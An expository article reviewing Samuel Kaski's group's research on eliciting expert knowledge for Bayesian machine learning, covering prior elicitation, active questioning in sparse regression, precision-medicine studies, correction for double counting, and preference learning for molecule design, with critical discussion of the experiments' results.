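# Samuel Kaski's work on expert knowledge and prior elicitation for machine learning

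## Prior elicitation and how Kaski's group recast it

Prior elicitation is a Bayesian technique for putting a person's knowledge into a statistical model. An interviewer asks an expert structured questions and turns her answers into a probability distribution, which the model then combines with data. Samuel Kaski, a professor of machine learning at Aalto University in Finland and at the University of Manchester, and his group have worked on a version for problems with little data and hundreds or thousands of unknown quantities. Kaski did nearly all of this work with coauthors.

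### Bayes' rule and the expert

A Bayesian analysis starts from a model with unknown quantities in it, collectively θ. In a model of how cancer patients respond to a drug, θ might hold one number per gene mutation, the size of that mutation's effect on the response. The prior, p(θ), is a probability distribution that states what the analyst believes about θ before he looks at the present data. The likelihood, p(y|θ), is the probability of the observed data y if θ had a given value. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, which states what to believe about θ once the data are in:

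p(θ|y) = p(y|θ) p(θ) / p(y)

The denominator does not depend on θ and only scales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. After the data are observed, a value of θ is credible to the extent that it was plausible beforehand and made those data likely.

Prior elicitation is one way to obtain the prior distribution p(θ). *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a review with Kaski among its twelve authors, distinguishes the expert, who knows the subject matter, from the analyst, who builds the model and asks the questions. Software can take over some or all of the analyst's role. The review defines elicitation to include both interviewing the expert and computing a distribution from the answers, since an answer like "probably somewhere between 5 and 10" is not yet a distribution.

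With plenty of data, the choice of prior hardly matters. Suppose we are estimating a single quantity, and the prior is exactly as uncertain as one measurement. After one measurement, the best estimate lies halfway between the prior estimate and the measured value. After a hundred, the prior estimate has a weight of 1 in 101. The prior matters much more when a linear model has more features (input variables) than samples, which statisticians call the "small n, large p" problem, for n samples and p features. Infinitely many settings of θ then fit the data equally well, so only the prior can distinguish between them.

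Precision medicine, which tries to choose a treatment from the patient's own genome and other measurements, constantly faces this problem. Sequencing yields thousands of features per patient, while each observed drug response is expensive. One data set Kaski has presented, on the blood cancer multiple myeloma, has 51 samples. Soare, Ammad-ud-din and Kaski (2016), in *Regression with n→1 by Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, considered the extreme case of a patient whose disease may follow different regression weights from everyone else's, so that the relevant sample size shrinks towards one. They assumed that the analyst had already used everything that could be extracted automatically from databases, leaving only what a doctor or geneticist knows but has never written down in a usable form.

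### The classical method and its limits

Elicitation research goes back to the 1960s. In 1967 Robert Winkler compared four ways of questioning people about an unknown proportion. In one technique from that period, the expert states her best estimate, imagines seeing a sample with a certain composition, and says what her estimate would then be. Joseph Kadane and colleagues extended elicitation to linear regression in 1980. They asked the expert to predict the outcome at specified settings of the features, because even experienced people have trouble stating their beliefs about regression coefficients. She first gave the median, the value she thought the outcome was equally likely to fall above or below, and then some higher quantiles. Next she imagined that certain results had come in, and predicted again. The analyst then derived a prior on the coefficients from her answers. In 1988 Paul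 Garthwaite and James Dickey published a variant that dropped the most extreme quantiles, which people judge badly, and nearly all of the imaginary data, because people revise their opinions too little in response to it. In all of these methods, the analyst fits a convenient distribution to the answers before the real data come in.

*An Elicitation Method for Multiple Linear Regression Models* (Garthwaite and Dickey, 1990) illustrates how much work elicitation can take. Garthwaite and Dickey interviewed an industrial chemist who wanted to manufacture a fluoride compound and thought that the yield depended on temperature, contact time and the quantities of two gases. The model therefore had five coefficients, including the constant. The chemist chose ten settings of the variables, gave or approved 27 medians and quartiles, and answered two questions about experimental error. When his answers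 were inconsistent, the program proposed consistent values for him to accept or change. He thought the resulting coefficients represented his opinion quite well. The distribution's spread was less convincing, because at the most favourable settings it gave a fair chance of a yield above 100 percent, which is impossible.

The procedure is manageable with five coefficients, but with 500 features it would require about 3,000 medians and quartiles and about 125,000 chosen settings, because the number of settings grows with the square of the number of features. For each prediction, the expert would also have to picture a case described by 500 values. Mikkola and colleagues consider it infeasible to scale the 1980 method to hundreds of features. The method also wastes some of the expert's effort, because an analyst who has not yet looked at the data cannot know which questions the data would have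 answered, or which features hardly affect the predictions that matter.

### From search terms to patient features

The group's alternative came partly from search tools that Kaski had worked on with colleagues in Helsinki. They called the approach interactive intent modelling, in which the tool learns what a user is looking for from her reactions when she cannot express it as a query. The tool represented each keyword by the documents containing it and modelled the user's interest in the keyword as a weighted sum over those documents. She rated some of the displayed keywords, a regression re-estimated the weights, and the tool displayed new keywords. It selected them by estimated interest plus a bonus for uncertainty, so that keywords with uncertain estimates were also shown. In one experiment, 30 people searched about 60 million scientific abstracts for material for an essay, and the interactive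 tool helped them find relevant documents that typed queries tended to miss.

In *Interactive intent modelling*, a talk at a data mining workshop in August 2017, Kaski (2017) presented knowledge elicitation as a continuation of this work. He replaced keywords with patient features, and relevance to a search with relevance to predicting whether a treatment works. Kaski noted on one slide that users are lazy about giving feedback, so a system should get as much as possible from each bit of effort. This also applies to oncologists, whose time is scarcer than a searcher's.

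In the talk, Kaski described two ways to make the transfer. The first keeps the search tool's multi-armed bandit (a method for repeated choices that balances promising options against little-explored ones) as a separate model of the user. Kaski credited the bandit with handling that balance explicitly, but objected that it does not directly aim at accurate predictions. The objection is sound, because a bandit that looks for relevant features will ask about features the expert is likely to call relevant, even where the data have already shown that they are. The second way chooses each question by how much the answer should improve the predictions, as a scientist would choose the next experiment.

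### The five-part scheme

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction*, worked out the second way. Pedram Daee, Tomi Peltola and Marta Soare contributed equally and Kaski was the fourth author; the journal *Machine Learning* published the final version in 2017. Their scheme has five components:

1. An observation model, p(y|x,θ), which gives the probability of an outcome y for a case with features x. This is the ordinary likelihood.
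2. A feedback model, p(f|θ), which gives the probability of each answer f that the expert could give, if θ had a given value.
3. A joint prior over θ and any further unknowns in the two models. How reliable the expert is can be one of them.
4. A query algorithm and a user interface, which select the next question and put it to the expert.
5. An update of the whole model after each answer, by Bayes' rule.

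The program first computes the posterior for θ from the training set alone, however vague that posterior may be. It then uses this posterior and the feedback model to estimate how likely the expert is to give each possible answer to each candidate question. The query algorithm ranks the questions by how far their answers would shift the predictions, weighting each answer by its probability. A question scores low if its answer is easy to predict or if no answer would change much. The expert answers the top question, the program updates the posterior, and the algorithm ranks the questions again. The group used approximations instead of exact calculation to make the procedure fast enough for a person to sit through.

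A small example with invented numbers shows what the feedback model does. Suppose that the data give a mutation a 20 percent chance of affecting the drug response, and that the expert is right nine times out of ten on such questions. If she answers that the mutation matters, the probability rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

If the expert is right only six times out of ten, the same answer raises the probability to 0.27. The analyst treats the answer as evidence and weights it by the expert's assumed reliability.

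This work departs from classical practice in two ways. The first is the order, which Soare and colleagues describe as the reverse of usual prior elicitation because they start with an estimate from data and then improve it by elicitation. The second is how the expert's answers are treated, and here the two papers differ. The basic method of Soare and colleagues assumes that the expert knows the exact coefficient, so the program replaces its own estimate with hers. They call this assumption very simplifying for personalised medicine. Daee and colleagues treat her answers as noisy data, so the program can give less weight to a doubtful answer and needs no special step to reconcile conflicting ones, whereas the chemist and his program had to go back and forth until his numbers agreed.

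The reversal changes less in the mathematics than it might seem to. Write D for the training data and F for the expert's answers. The final posterior is

p(θ|D,F) ∝ p(F|θ) p(D|θ) p(θ),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The factors multiply in any order. An analyst who collected the same answers first, turned them into a prior and added the data later would arrive at exactly the same posterior. So the gain from asking second lies entirely in the choice of questions, and it is largest when there are far more possible questions than the expert has patience for. With five coefficients there would be little to gain. With thousands of mutations, the choice of questions decides whether elicitation is feasible at all, which is why Daee and colleagues say that their approach goes beyond "pure prior elicitation".

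Multiplying p(F|θ) by p(D|θ) also assumes that the expert's answers and the training data are separate sources of evidence about θ. This is reasonable if she answers from her own training and experience, but not if the interface has shown her what the model learned from the data and her answers partly repeat it, because the formula then counts the same evidence twice.

Parts of the scheme had precedents. Mikkola and colleagues trace the idea of treating an expert's statements as data to work by Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown in 1979. In that work the analyst wants to recover the expert's own belief, whereas Kaski's group uses her answers to learn about θ directly. Daee and colleagues present two earlier systems as instances of their scheme. In one, by Andrés Cano and colleagues, the expert says whether a link exists between two variables in a network, the feedback model assumes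 she is right with a certain probability, and the program asks next about the most informative link. The other, by Leanna House and colleagues, lets a user drag points around on a plot of the data and has no query algorithm. Kaski's group added a way to combine these pieces for prediction with few samples and many features, and made it fast enough for live use. They worked it out for sparse regression, a linear model in which only a few features have any effect.

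### Knowledge and preferences

In both the search engine and the drug model, a person reacts to items on a screen and a program infers hidden weights from her reactions. Daee and colleagues distinguish the two by their goals. Much of interactive machine learning, they write, aims to identify the user's preferences or opinions, whereas they aim to use expert knowledge alongside the data to build a better prediction model.

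Knowledge elicitation has an outside test that preference elicitation lacks, because data can show that an expert's answer is wrong. A searcher who rates a keyword highly may be careless or change her mind, but she is rating her own interest, and nobody else knows it better. A geneticist who says that a mutation affects the response to a drug is making a claim about patients, and new patients can show that she is mistaken, even if she is sincere and consistent. The analyst can set some cases aside, predict them with and without the expert's answers, and compare the errors.

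The five components do not enforce the distinction. Daee and colleagues note that a feedback model can equally well represent the quality of a user's knowledge or her interests. The analyst decides which of the two θ stands for, and that choice determines whether a surprising answer is treated as a possible error about the world or as information about the person who gave it.

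## Asking experts which features matter in sparse regression

In sparse regression, only a few features matter. An analyst who knew which ones might need only 100 samples, even with 800 features. The analyst can seldom identify them from so few samples, but an expert may be able to, even without knowing any statistics. Most of the group's experiments between 2016 and 2019 concern this case or a similar one.

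### A prior with a spike at zero

Daee and colleagues model each outcome as a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The weight, or coefficient, of feature j is w_j. Its prior is a "spike-and-slab" distribution, which mixes two possibilities:

- with probability ρ the feature is relevant, and w_j comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ψ² (the slab);
- with probability 1 − ρ it is irrelevant, and w_j is exactly zero (the spike).

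The inclusion probability ρ states what share of the features the analyst expects to matter.

Daee and colleagues allow two kinds of answer. An expert who can estimate a feature's coefficient gives a number, which the feedback model treats as the true value plus normal noise with standard deviation ω. An expert who knows less says only whether the feature is relevant, and the model treats this answer as correct with probability π.

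Leave the data aside for a moment and suppose that ρ = 0.3. If the expert is right nine times out of ten and says "relevant", the probability that the feature matters rises to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

Suppose a feature has a prior probability ρ = 0.3 of being relevant. If the expert's answers are correct with probability π = 0.9, the answer "relevant" raises the feature's probability to 0.79, and "not relevant" lowers it to 0.05. With π = 0.7, the same answers move it only to 0.50 and 0.16. Daee and colleagues used these values in their experiments on reviews, with π = 0.9 for simulated experts and π = 0.7 for real people.

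An expert who calls a feature relevant doesn't indicate whether its effect is positive or negative. The slab is centred on zero, so the best guess for the coefficient before seeing any data is still zero, but a large coefficient now needs less support from the data. The usefulness of the expert's answer therefore depends on having enough data to determine the sign, which mattered a good deal in the cancer study described below.

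### Choosing the next question

The program measures how much an answer would teach by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. Here it compares the model's prediction for a case after the answer with its prediction before. The next question concerns the feature j with the highest value of

E[ Σ_i KL( p(y | x_i, D, F, f_j) ‖ p(y | x_i, D, F) ) ],

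where D is the training data, F the answers so far, f_j the possible answer about feature j, and x_i the features of training case i. The sum runs over all the training cases. The expectation E averages over the answers the expert could give. If a feature has a 0.3 chance of being relevant and π = 0.9, for instance, the chance of hearing "relevant" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The program waits for each answer before picking the next question because the prior's spike at zero makes the expected gain from a question depend on the expert's earlier answers. With an ordinary normal prior and an expert who estimates coefficients, the expected gain would not depend on her answers, and the analyst could list all the questions in advance. Daee and colleagues compared the two approaches on artificial data with 10 samples and 100 features. Re-ranking after every answer reduced the error faster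 than using a fixed list, and the difference was larger when the expert gave coefficient values, since those answers are more informative.

Exact calculation is infeasible because 824 features have 2^824 combinations of relevant and irrelevant ones, roughly 10^248, and the program would have to redo the calculation for every candidate question and every possible answer. Daee and colleagues instead approximate the posterior of the coefficients by a normal distribution, mainly with expectation propagation, which replaces the factors in Bayes' rule that are hard to compute with by simpler ones and adjusts these until they fit. Running this in full for each candidate is still too slow, so they run only one round of adjustments. The resulting ranking is rough, and the case for using it depends on how well it performs in experiments.

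### Experiments on reviews

Daee and colleagues tested this on artificial data with ten samples and ten relevant features, raising the total number of features from 12 to 200. At 200 features, 50 answers to questions the program chose gave good predictions on new cases, while 50 answers to questions in random order still left a large error. The program needs some data to choose well. With 100 features and fewer than ten samples, its choices began to beat random order only after 20 to 30 answers. These simulations also gave the model the true share of relevant features and the true noise level, which no analyst would have.

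In the next test, Daee and colleagues used real reviews and predicted each one's star rating from the words in it. They used 465 words for Yelp restaurant reviews, and 824 words and two-word phrases for Amazon kitchen appliance reviews. The model learned from 100 reviews and was tested on 1,000. To simulate an expert, they fitted the same kind of model to the remaining reviews, about 3,000 for Yelp. The simulated expert called a word relevant if its probability of relevance in that model was above 0.9, irrelevant if it was below 0.1, and otherwise gave no answer.

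They then compared asking questions with collecting more reviews. The table gives the number of questions or extra reviews needed on Yelp to reduce the mean squared error (MSE, the average squared gap between predicted and true ratings) to a given level.

| MSE reached | Chosen questions | Random questions | Actively chosen extra reviews | Random extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 21 |
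| 1.18 | 25 | 185 | 12 | 94 |
| 1.16 | 85 | 324 | 44 | 241 |

By this measure, a well-chosen question was as useful as almost four randomly collected reviews. On the Amazon data, it was as useful as about one. Either rate would be very helpful in studies where each additional sample requires another patient.

The improvement is small, though. Daee and colleagues report an error of 1.2036 before any questions, so 25 questions reduced it by about 2 percent and 85 questions by less than 4 percent. Comparing answers with reviews also favours the simulated expert, because her answers summarised some 3,000 reviews that the model had not seen. It is not surprising that a few such answers could replace dozens of reviews. A real person's answers might replace more or fewer, and this experiment does not show which.

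In the study with real people, ten university students and researchers marked each of the 824 Amazon features as relevant, not relevant or uncertain. The program then used these answers one at a time, either in the order it chose or in random order, with 40 different training sets. The chosen order worked better than the random order for all ten participants, and the difference was statistically significant from the first answer. After about 200 answers, the program had achieved most of the improvement possible with each person's full set.

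Collecting the answers beforehand made the comparison fair, because both orders used the same judgements. But it meant that the program never questioned anyone directly, so the study does not show how people respond to a sequence of questions that a machine has picked. The features were also easy to judge, since anyone who has shopped online can guess which words go with a bad product review.

Asking questions in random order is a weak baseline, because an analyst would more likely ask the expert to name the features that matter. Daee and colleagues included something close to this as a comparison, an "oracle" that asks first about the words that the full data set shows to be relevant. On the Amazon data there were 26 such words, and the program needed about 140 questions to do better than the oracle had done with those 26, so an expert who could list them unprompted would have saved a lot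 of time. On the Yelp data the program stayed close to the oracle in the early questions, so the method's advantage over simply asking for a list probably varies a good deal between problems.

### A live test with machine learning researchers

Micallef, Sundin and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Elicitation of Knowledge on Feature Relevance Improves Predictions*, questioned people live. Kaski was the last of the eight authors, and the paper appeared at a conference on user interfaces in March 2017. The participants were 23 doctoral students and postdocs in machine learning. They helped a model predict, from 457 keywords, how often papers would be cited in artificial intelligence relative to other fields. The data set had 162 papers, half for training and half for testing. Each participant saw ten keywords at a time for 20 rounds and marked the ones they expected to go with more citations.

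A bandit algorithm chose the keywords. It was similar to the one in the group's search tool, but it represented each keyword by the groups of papers in which it occurred. Eleven participants saw keywords chosen by this algorithm, and twelve saw keywords in random order.

The program treated answers more crudely than the spike-and-slab model did. If a participant marked a keyword, the program replaced the prior on its coefficient with one that allowed only positive values. Otherwise, the prior stayed the same. Kaski's later objection to bandits, that they look for relevant features instead of better predictions, has less force here because only a "yes" could change the model. But the program had no π to discount a doubtful "yes", and Micallef and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be sensitive to mistakes.

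Without any answers, the MSE was 0.93. With the participants' answers, it averaged 0.84, and the share of the variation in citations that the model explained rose from about 7 to 16 percent. Predictions improved for every participant. Because that average covers both groups, it measures the benefit of asking at all, not the effect of the bandit. To test the bandit, Micallef and colleagues measured the widest gap between the two groups' average error curves, then reshuffled the participants between the groups a million times. A gap that wide appeared in 2.6 percent of the reshuffles (p = 0.026). The bandit's advantage was mostly in the early rounds, when its predictions improved faster.

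That is reasonable evidence for a study of this size, and the participants were judging a subject they knew professionally. However, the screen showed a summary of the training data next to the keywords, and most participants consulted it, so some of their answers may have repeated what the model had already learned from the same papers.

### Genomics and two cancer specialists

The group had intended the method for precision medicine from the start. *Improving genomics-based predictions for precision medicine through active elicitation of expert knowledge* (Sundin, Peltola et al., 2018, *Bioinformatics*), with Kaski as last author, applied the spike-and-slab model to it in two studies. The expert could now also give the direction of an effect, for instance that a mutation makes cancer cells more sensitive to a drug. A new "targeted" version of the algorithm chose questions for their effect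 on the prediction for one particular patient, instead of for the whole training set.

The first study again used a simulated expert. According to Martinelli's (2023) Bordeaux seminar, *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for health*, the task was to predict four blood measures, such as HDL cholesterol and triglycerides, from 3,107 genetic variants. The model was trained on data from 1,000 people, and the simulated expert's answers came from an earlier analysis of 24,925 people. Using all the answers lowered the MSE from 0.999 to 0.984. The change is small because genetic variants explain little of the variation in these measures, but the share that the model could predict rose from 1.8 to 3.2 percent.

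Random questioning made almost no progress in this study, even after 1,000 questions, because only 109 of some 12,400 possible questions concerned a variant that the simulated expert considered relevant. A random set of 1,000 questions would include about nine of them.

The second study involved real specialists, a senior researcher and a doctoral candidate who both worked on multiple myeloma. The data were the responses of cells from 44 patients to 12 drugs, with 2,942 genomic features. A model without expert answers had a mean squared error of 1.050, compared with 1.079 for always predicting the average response. The doctoral candidate's answers reduced the error to 1.040, and the senior researcher's reduced it to 1.025. With the senior researcher's answers, the model correctly predicted which of two patients' cells would respond more strongly 59.7 percent of the time, up from 57.7 percent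 without them and compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is a real gain on a very hard problem, but the predictions are still too inaccurate to guide a doctor's choice of drug.

Nearly all of the reduction in error came from the experts' answers about direction. When Sundin and colleagues kept only the information that a feature was relevant, the error fell to 1.048 for either expert. Data from 44 patients are not enough to establish the sign of most effects, so knowing that a mutation matters helps little unless the expert also says whether its effect is positive or negative.

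The abstract's main claim about effort is that the method cut the expert's workload to about 11 percent of a baseline. The baseline is asking questions in random order, and the 11 percent is an average over two people. To reach 80 percent of the possible improvement, the targeted version needed 230 questions to the senior researcher, or 17 percent of the 1,362 needed in random order, and 81 to the doctoral candidate, or 5 percent of 1,619. The targeted version picks a separate series of questions for each patient, so these counts are per patient, although an expert would not have to answer the same question twice.

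The original version of the algorithm, which chooses questions for all patients at once, was erratic. With the doctoral candidate it reached the 80 percent mark after 35 questions, but the improvement did not last. With the senior researcher it needed 1,871 questions, more than when they were asked in random order. Martinelli, then a postdoctoral researcher at Aalto, asked on a slide why the error did not fall steadily with more answers, and noted that the model assumed the experts were right 19 times out of 20. If they were right less often, a few wrong answers early on could have had a lasting effect on the model's predictions.

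Sundin, Peltola and colleagues give more detail about the answers in an earlier preprint on the same disease, *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation* (2017). They collected the answers on a form covering 168 mutations and other markers for each of the 12 drugs, 2,016 combinations in all. The senior researcher answered "I don't know" to 1,771 of them and the doctoral candidate to 1,563. Both had seen the data before, and they were instructed to answer from knowledge alone, without looking anything up.

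Given these counts, the targeted algorithm may have saved the senior researcher little work on a list of this length. She could answer questions about only 245 combinations, so most questions asked in random order would be ones she could not answer. But if she had skimmed the form and filled in what she knew, she would have given 245 answers, about as many as the 230 questions the algorithm needed in the later study to get most of the benefit. She would still have had to read the whole list, which would be a serious burden with thousands of genes instead of 168 markers.

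The preprint also tested a bandit that learned which combinations the expert was likely to be able to answer, which the information-gain rule does not take into account. The bandit needed 191 questions to reach half of the possible improvement with the senior researcher, compared with 496 for the information-gain rule, but 562 with the doctoral candidate, compared with 43. One person in each group is too few to conclude that a bandit suits an expert who often has no answer, and the results also varied for other reasons. The senior researcher's answers reduced the error by 8 percent in the preprint, which used 51 patient samples, but by about 2 percent in the published paper, which used 44 samples and different prior settings.

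### Other things to ask about a feature

The myeloma result suggests that the content of the questions can matter as much as their order. The most informative answer would be the coefficient itself. In their 2016 paper on extremely small samples, Soare, Ammad-ud-din and Kaski assumed that experts could give this answer. They limited the number of questions, proposed a rule for allocating them, and derived conditions under which that rule is optimal. Their experiments used only simulated experts, on artificial and genomic data. Since real experts find coefficients hard to state, the paper is better read as showing what ideal answers could add.

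In 2017, Homayun Afrabandpey, Tomi Peltola and Kaski instead asked an easier question, whether two features are similar. Someone may not know how much the word "flimsy" lowers a rating but still be sure that it has much the same effect as "fragile". According to Daee and colleagues, the method uses these judgements to build the prior's covariance matrix, a table of which coefficients should vary together. The prior is used in a ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients towards zero without setting any to exactly zero. A review containing "flimsy" then also informs the model's estimate for "fragile", which helps when each word appears in only a few reviews. The drawback is the number of possible questions, since 824 features form about 339,000 pairs. In 2019 the three researchers published a version that chooses which pair to ask about next.

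## Models of how people answer: correcting feedback and learning preferences

The feedback models in the regression studies gave the expert a fixed chance of being right, regardless of what she had seen on the screen. If she has seen what the program learned from the training data, her answers can lead it to count those data twice and become too confident in patterns that may be due to chance in a small sample. Kaski's group calls this overfitting. Avoiding it requires a better user model, one that describes how the expert arrives at her answers.

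### Removing the machine's estimate from the answer

In *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) proposed a model of how people give feedback after seeing the machine's estimates. Kaski was the last of the four authors, and the paper appeared at a conference on user interfaces in 2018. They assume that the person combines her own knowledge with the displayed estimate by Bayes' rule. Her answer is then a posterior probability, and the analyst can divide the machine's estimate out of it to find what she added, so the estimate isn't counted twice. Hiding the estimates would also prevent double counting, but Daee and colleagues argue that people often need to see them to give useful feedback.

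The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. Let m be the probability of relevance that the machine displays and r the probability that the person reports. The strength of her own evidence, A, follows from

A / (1 − A) = [r / (1 − r)] / [m / (1 − m)].

When A is 0.5, the person's answer adds nothing to the data. In the group's experiment on product reviews, the machine displayed 0.89 for the word "best", and people answered 0.90 on average. The odds are 8.1 and 9, their ratio is 1.1, and A is about 0.53, so people added almost no new knowledge. For "recommend", the machine displayed 0.16 and people answered 0.74. The ratio of the odds is about 15 and A is about 0.94, so people supplied strong evidence that was missing from the data.

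Combining A with the machine's estimate gives exactly the probability that the person reported. The correction therefore amounts to accepting her answer about that word as final, leaving aside what her answers about other words imply. Without the correction, the program would treat the reported 0.90 as new evidence and raise "best" to 0.99. It would raise "recommend" only to 0.35, although people had seen the machine's low estimate and rejected it. The correction thus reduces the effect of people's feedback when they agree with the machine and increases it when they disagree.

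Daee and colleagues tested this with 48 university students and researchers, using the same Amazon kitchen reviews and sparse regression as the group's earlier work. They trained the model on 500 reviews and tested it on 4,649 others. Each participant used sliders to rate how likely 70 words were to matter for the star rating. The researchers excluded three people who skipped most words or rushed. Of the remaining 45, 23 had sliders that started at zero and 22 had sliders that started at the machine's estimates.

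Without any answers, the MSE was 1.835. Raw answers reduced it to 1.749 for the group that saw no estimates and 1.744 for the group that did. The correction lowered the second group's MSE to 1.705 and improved the predictions for each of the 22 people.

The gain is consistent but may not come entirely from undoing double counting. Before the correction, the people who saw estimates did no worse than those who did not. Ten of the 22 said they had not considered the estimates much, yet the correction helped them too, though by less on average. They may have been influenced without noticing, or the gain may have come from giving their disagreements more weight. Applying the same formula to the group that saw no estimates would have helped separate these explanations, but Daee and colleagues report no such test.

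People also seem not to have followed Bayes' rule. For "disappointed", the machine displayed 0.99 and people answered 0.96 on average. The formula turns this into an A of about 0.2, as if they had evidence that the word was irrelevant, while the people who saw no estimates rated it at 0.85. More likely, participants agreed with the machine and were reluctant to claim near certainty. The correlations also suggest that people did not follow the rule. Answers correlated with the machine's estimates at 0.46 in the group that saw them and 0.33 in the group that did not. The correction lowered the first figure to −0.02, which Daee and colleagues take as a success. But if it had removed only the influence of the display, the correlation should have fallen only to about 0.33, because people and data agree to some extent anyway.

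Daee and colleagues acknowledge that people are not fully rational and that sliders encourage anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the starting number. An anchored expert may know a great deal but barely move the slider, and the formula would then imply that she knows almost nothing. The experiment also had only one round of questions. In a second round, the displayed estimates would already include the expert's earlier answers, and the program would have to keep track of that.

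### From beliefs to preferences

The correction uses an assumption about how people answer to infer something hidden from an answer. The same reasoning applies to comparisons, which are often easier to make than probability judgements. In *Probabilistic elicitation of expert knowledge through assessment of computer simulations*, Thomas, Pesonen and Corander (2020) used comparisons to recover a prior. All three were later coauthors, with Kaski, of the review by Mikkola and colleagues.

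In their method, the expert looks at two data sets that a model has simulated with different parameter values, and says which is more realistic. The method assumes that her odds of choosing the first data set equal the ratio of her belief in the first parameter value to her belief in the second. After enough comparisons, the analyst has a probability distribution over the parameter, and the expert doesn't need to know what the parameter means.

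Thomas and colleagues asked five Norwegians to compare simulated samples of 100 voters with what they knew of Norway and the United States. The parameter, between 0 and 1, controlled how widely the votes spread over parties. The average of the recovered distributions had a mean of 0.42 for Norway and 0.29 for the United States, which fits Norway's larger number of parties. In another version, participants judged single simulations as realistic or not. Some rejected nearly every simulation, so their distributions were almost flat. Paired comparisons avoid this problem because the expert has to pick one of two simulations.

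The centre of such a distribution is more trustworthy than its width. In a test with coin tosses, Thomas and colleagues programmed an automatic expert to be certain that the coin was fair. The method still returned a spread of values around one half, because a slightly biased coin often looks fair over 100 tosses.

Preference learning replaces "which is more realistic?" with "which do you prefer?". It assumes that the person has a hidden utility function f, which gives each option x a number for how much she values it. The standard formula for a choice between two options is

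P(x chosen over x′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[f(x) − f(x′)])).

If the utilities are equal, each option has a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives the better option a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives it 0.88. Only differences in utility matter, so adding the same constant to every option's utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. Thomas and colleagues assume this same formula, with the logarithm of the expert's belief in place of utility. To learn f, the program starts from a prior over possible utility functions and multiplies it by the probability of each observed choice, as it would with an expert's answers about features.

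The formula is also widely used outside this group. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues note in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* that researchers have used it in reinforcement learning from human feedback. For example, people compare several summaries of a text, and a program learns a utility function for summaries from their choices. This function, called the reward model, then guides the training of a language model.

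### Using preferences to find molecules

Much of Kaski's work on preferences uses Bayesian optimization, a way of finding the best option with few trials. The method builds a probabilistic model of an unknown function and chooses each trial by balancing promising options against uncertain ones. When the function is a person's utility, each trial is a question to that person. But a choice between two options reveals little about the person's utility when each option has many attributes.

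Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues (2020), in *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, replaced paired comparisons with a question that gets more information from each answer. For instance, the program fixes all but one attribute, and the person moves a slider to set the remaining one to the value she likes best. Because she prefers that value to every other value on the slider, her answer is equivalent to infinitely many paired comparisons. On a two-variable test function with a minimum of −1.03, 2,000 random paired comparisons led to a point with a value of 0.11. Random slider questions did as well within the first few answers.

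The researchers then asked people to place a camphor molecule on a copper surface in its most stable position. Three angles and three distances described the position, and each participant answered 24 questions, each about one of these values. Two materials scientists and one non-expert each did this twice, and a program giving random answers did it four times. A physics simulation then moved the molecule from each chosen position to the nearest stable one and computed its energy, where lower means more stable. The experts' positions led to energies between −1.01 and −1.03 electronvolts. The non-expert's led to −0.76 and −0.77, and the random program's best result was −0.96.

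Both experts seem to have been able to communicate the best configuration through the sliders, but they already knew it, so the experiment does not test whether the method helps anyone discover a configuration. The experts' advantage appeared only after the simulation had refined the positions. Before that, the experts' average energy was about the same as the non-expert's, because everyone had placed the molecule too high above the surface.

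The paper used preference learning to extract scientists' knowledge of which positions are stable. It describes their answers as preferences, but the computed energy could show that an answer was wrong.

Sundin, Voronov and colleagues (2022) included both kinds of task in *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design*. Their program generates candidate drug molecules and learns to produce ones with high scores. A chemist normally has to write the scoring function and adjust it by hand until the molecules look right. In the first task, the chemist names the properties that matter, and the program learns the acceptable range of each from her answers of "good" or "not good". This is close to learning a preference, since the scoring function represents her goal. Sundin and colleagues tested this task only with a simulated chemist, whose answers followed a standard formula for how drug-like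 a molecule is. About 100 answers were enough to improve the generated molecules.

In the second task, a medicinal chemist who was also an author of the paper judged whether molecules would act on the dopamine D2 receptor, a target of many psychiatric drugs. The chemist rated 100 molecules in each of three runs. The program chose them by repeatedly drawing one plausible version of the chemist's scoring function and showing the molecules that scored highest under it. A separate model, trained on a large public data set, then estimated how likely the newly generated molecules were to be active. The average estimate rose from 0.18 to 0.52. The best run went from 0.33 to 0.85, while another did not improve because its ten randomly chosen starting molecules were uninformative.

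This result is encouraging for so few answers, but it comes from one chemist and three runs, with a prediction model used instead of laboratory tests. Sundin and colleagues also assume that the chemist is right on average, though they expect real answers to be biased and suggest that a cognitive model of the chemist could estimate the biases.

A follow-up with Kaski as last author, *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* (Nahal, Menke and colleagues, 2024), explicitly dealt with questions of fact. A generator can exploit errors in a property predictor, producing molecules with high predicted scores that later fail in the laboratory. The team therefore asked chemists to confirm or refute such predictions and to say how confident they were, then retrained the predictor on the answers. The retrained predictor agreed better with the model that stood in for laboratory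 results. The chemists answered through *Metis*, an interface that can also train a reward model on likes and dislikes.

Questions about facts and about preferences can look almost identical on screen, and a single "dislike" button doesn't distinguish between them. If a chemist says that a molecule binds to a receptor, an experiment can show that she is wrong, but it doesn't address her objection that the molecule would be awkward to manufacture.

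### When the other options change the choice

Without an experiment to overrule the person, everything depends on the model of choice. De Peuter and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, give a hypothetical example in which the standard formula fails. Suppose that 70 percent of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30 percent a trip to London, both with free coffee. A third option is then added to the list, the same London trip without coffee, and now 40 percent choose London with coffee. For more than two options, the standard formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

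P(x_i chosen) = exp(f(x_i)) / Σ_j exp(f(x_j)).

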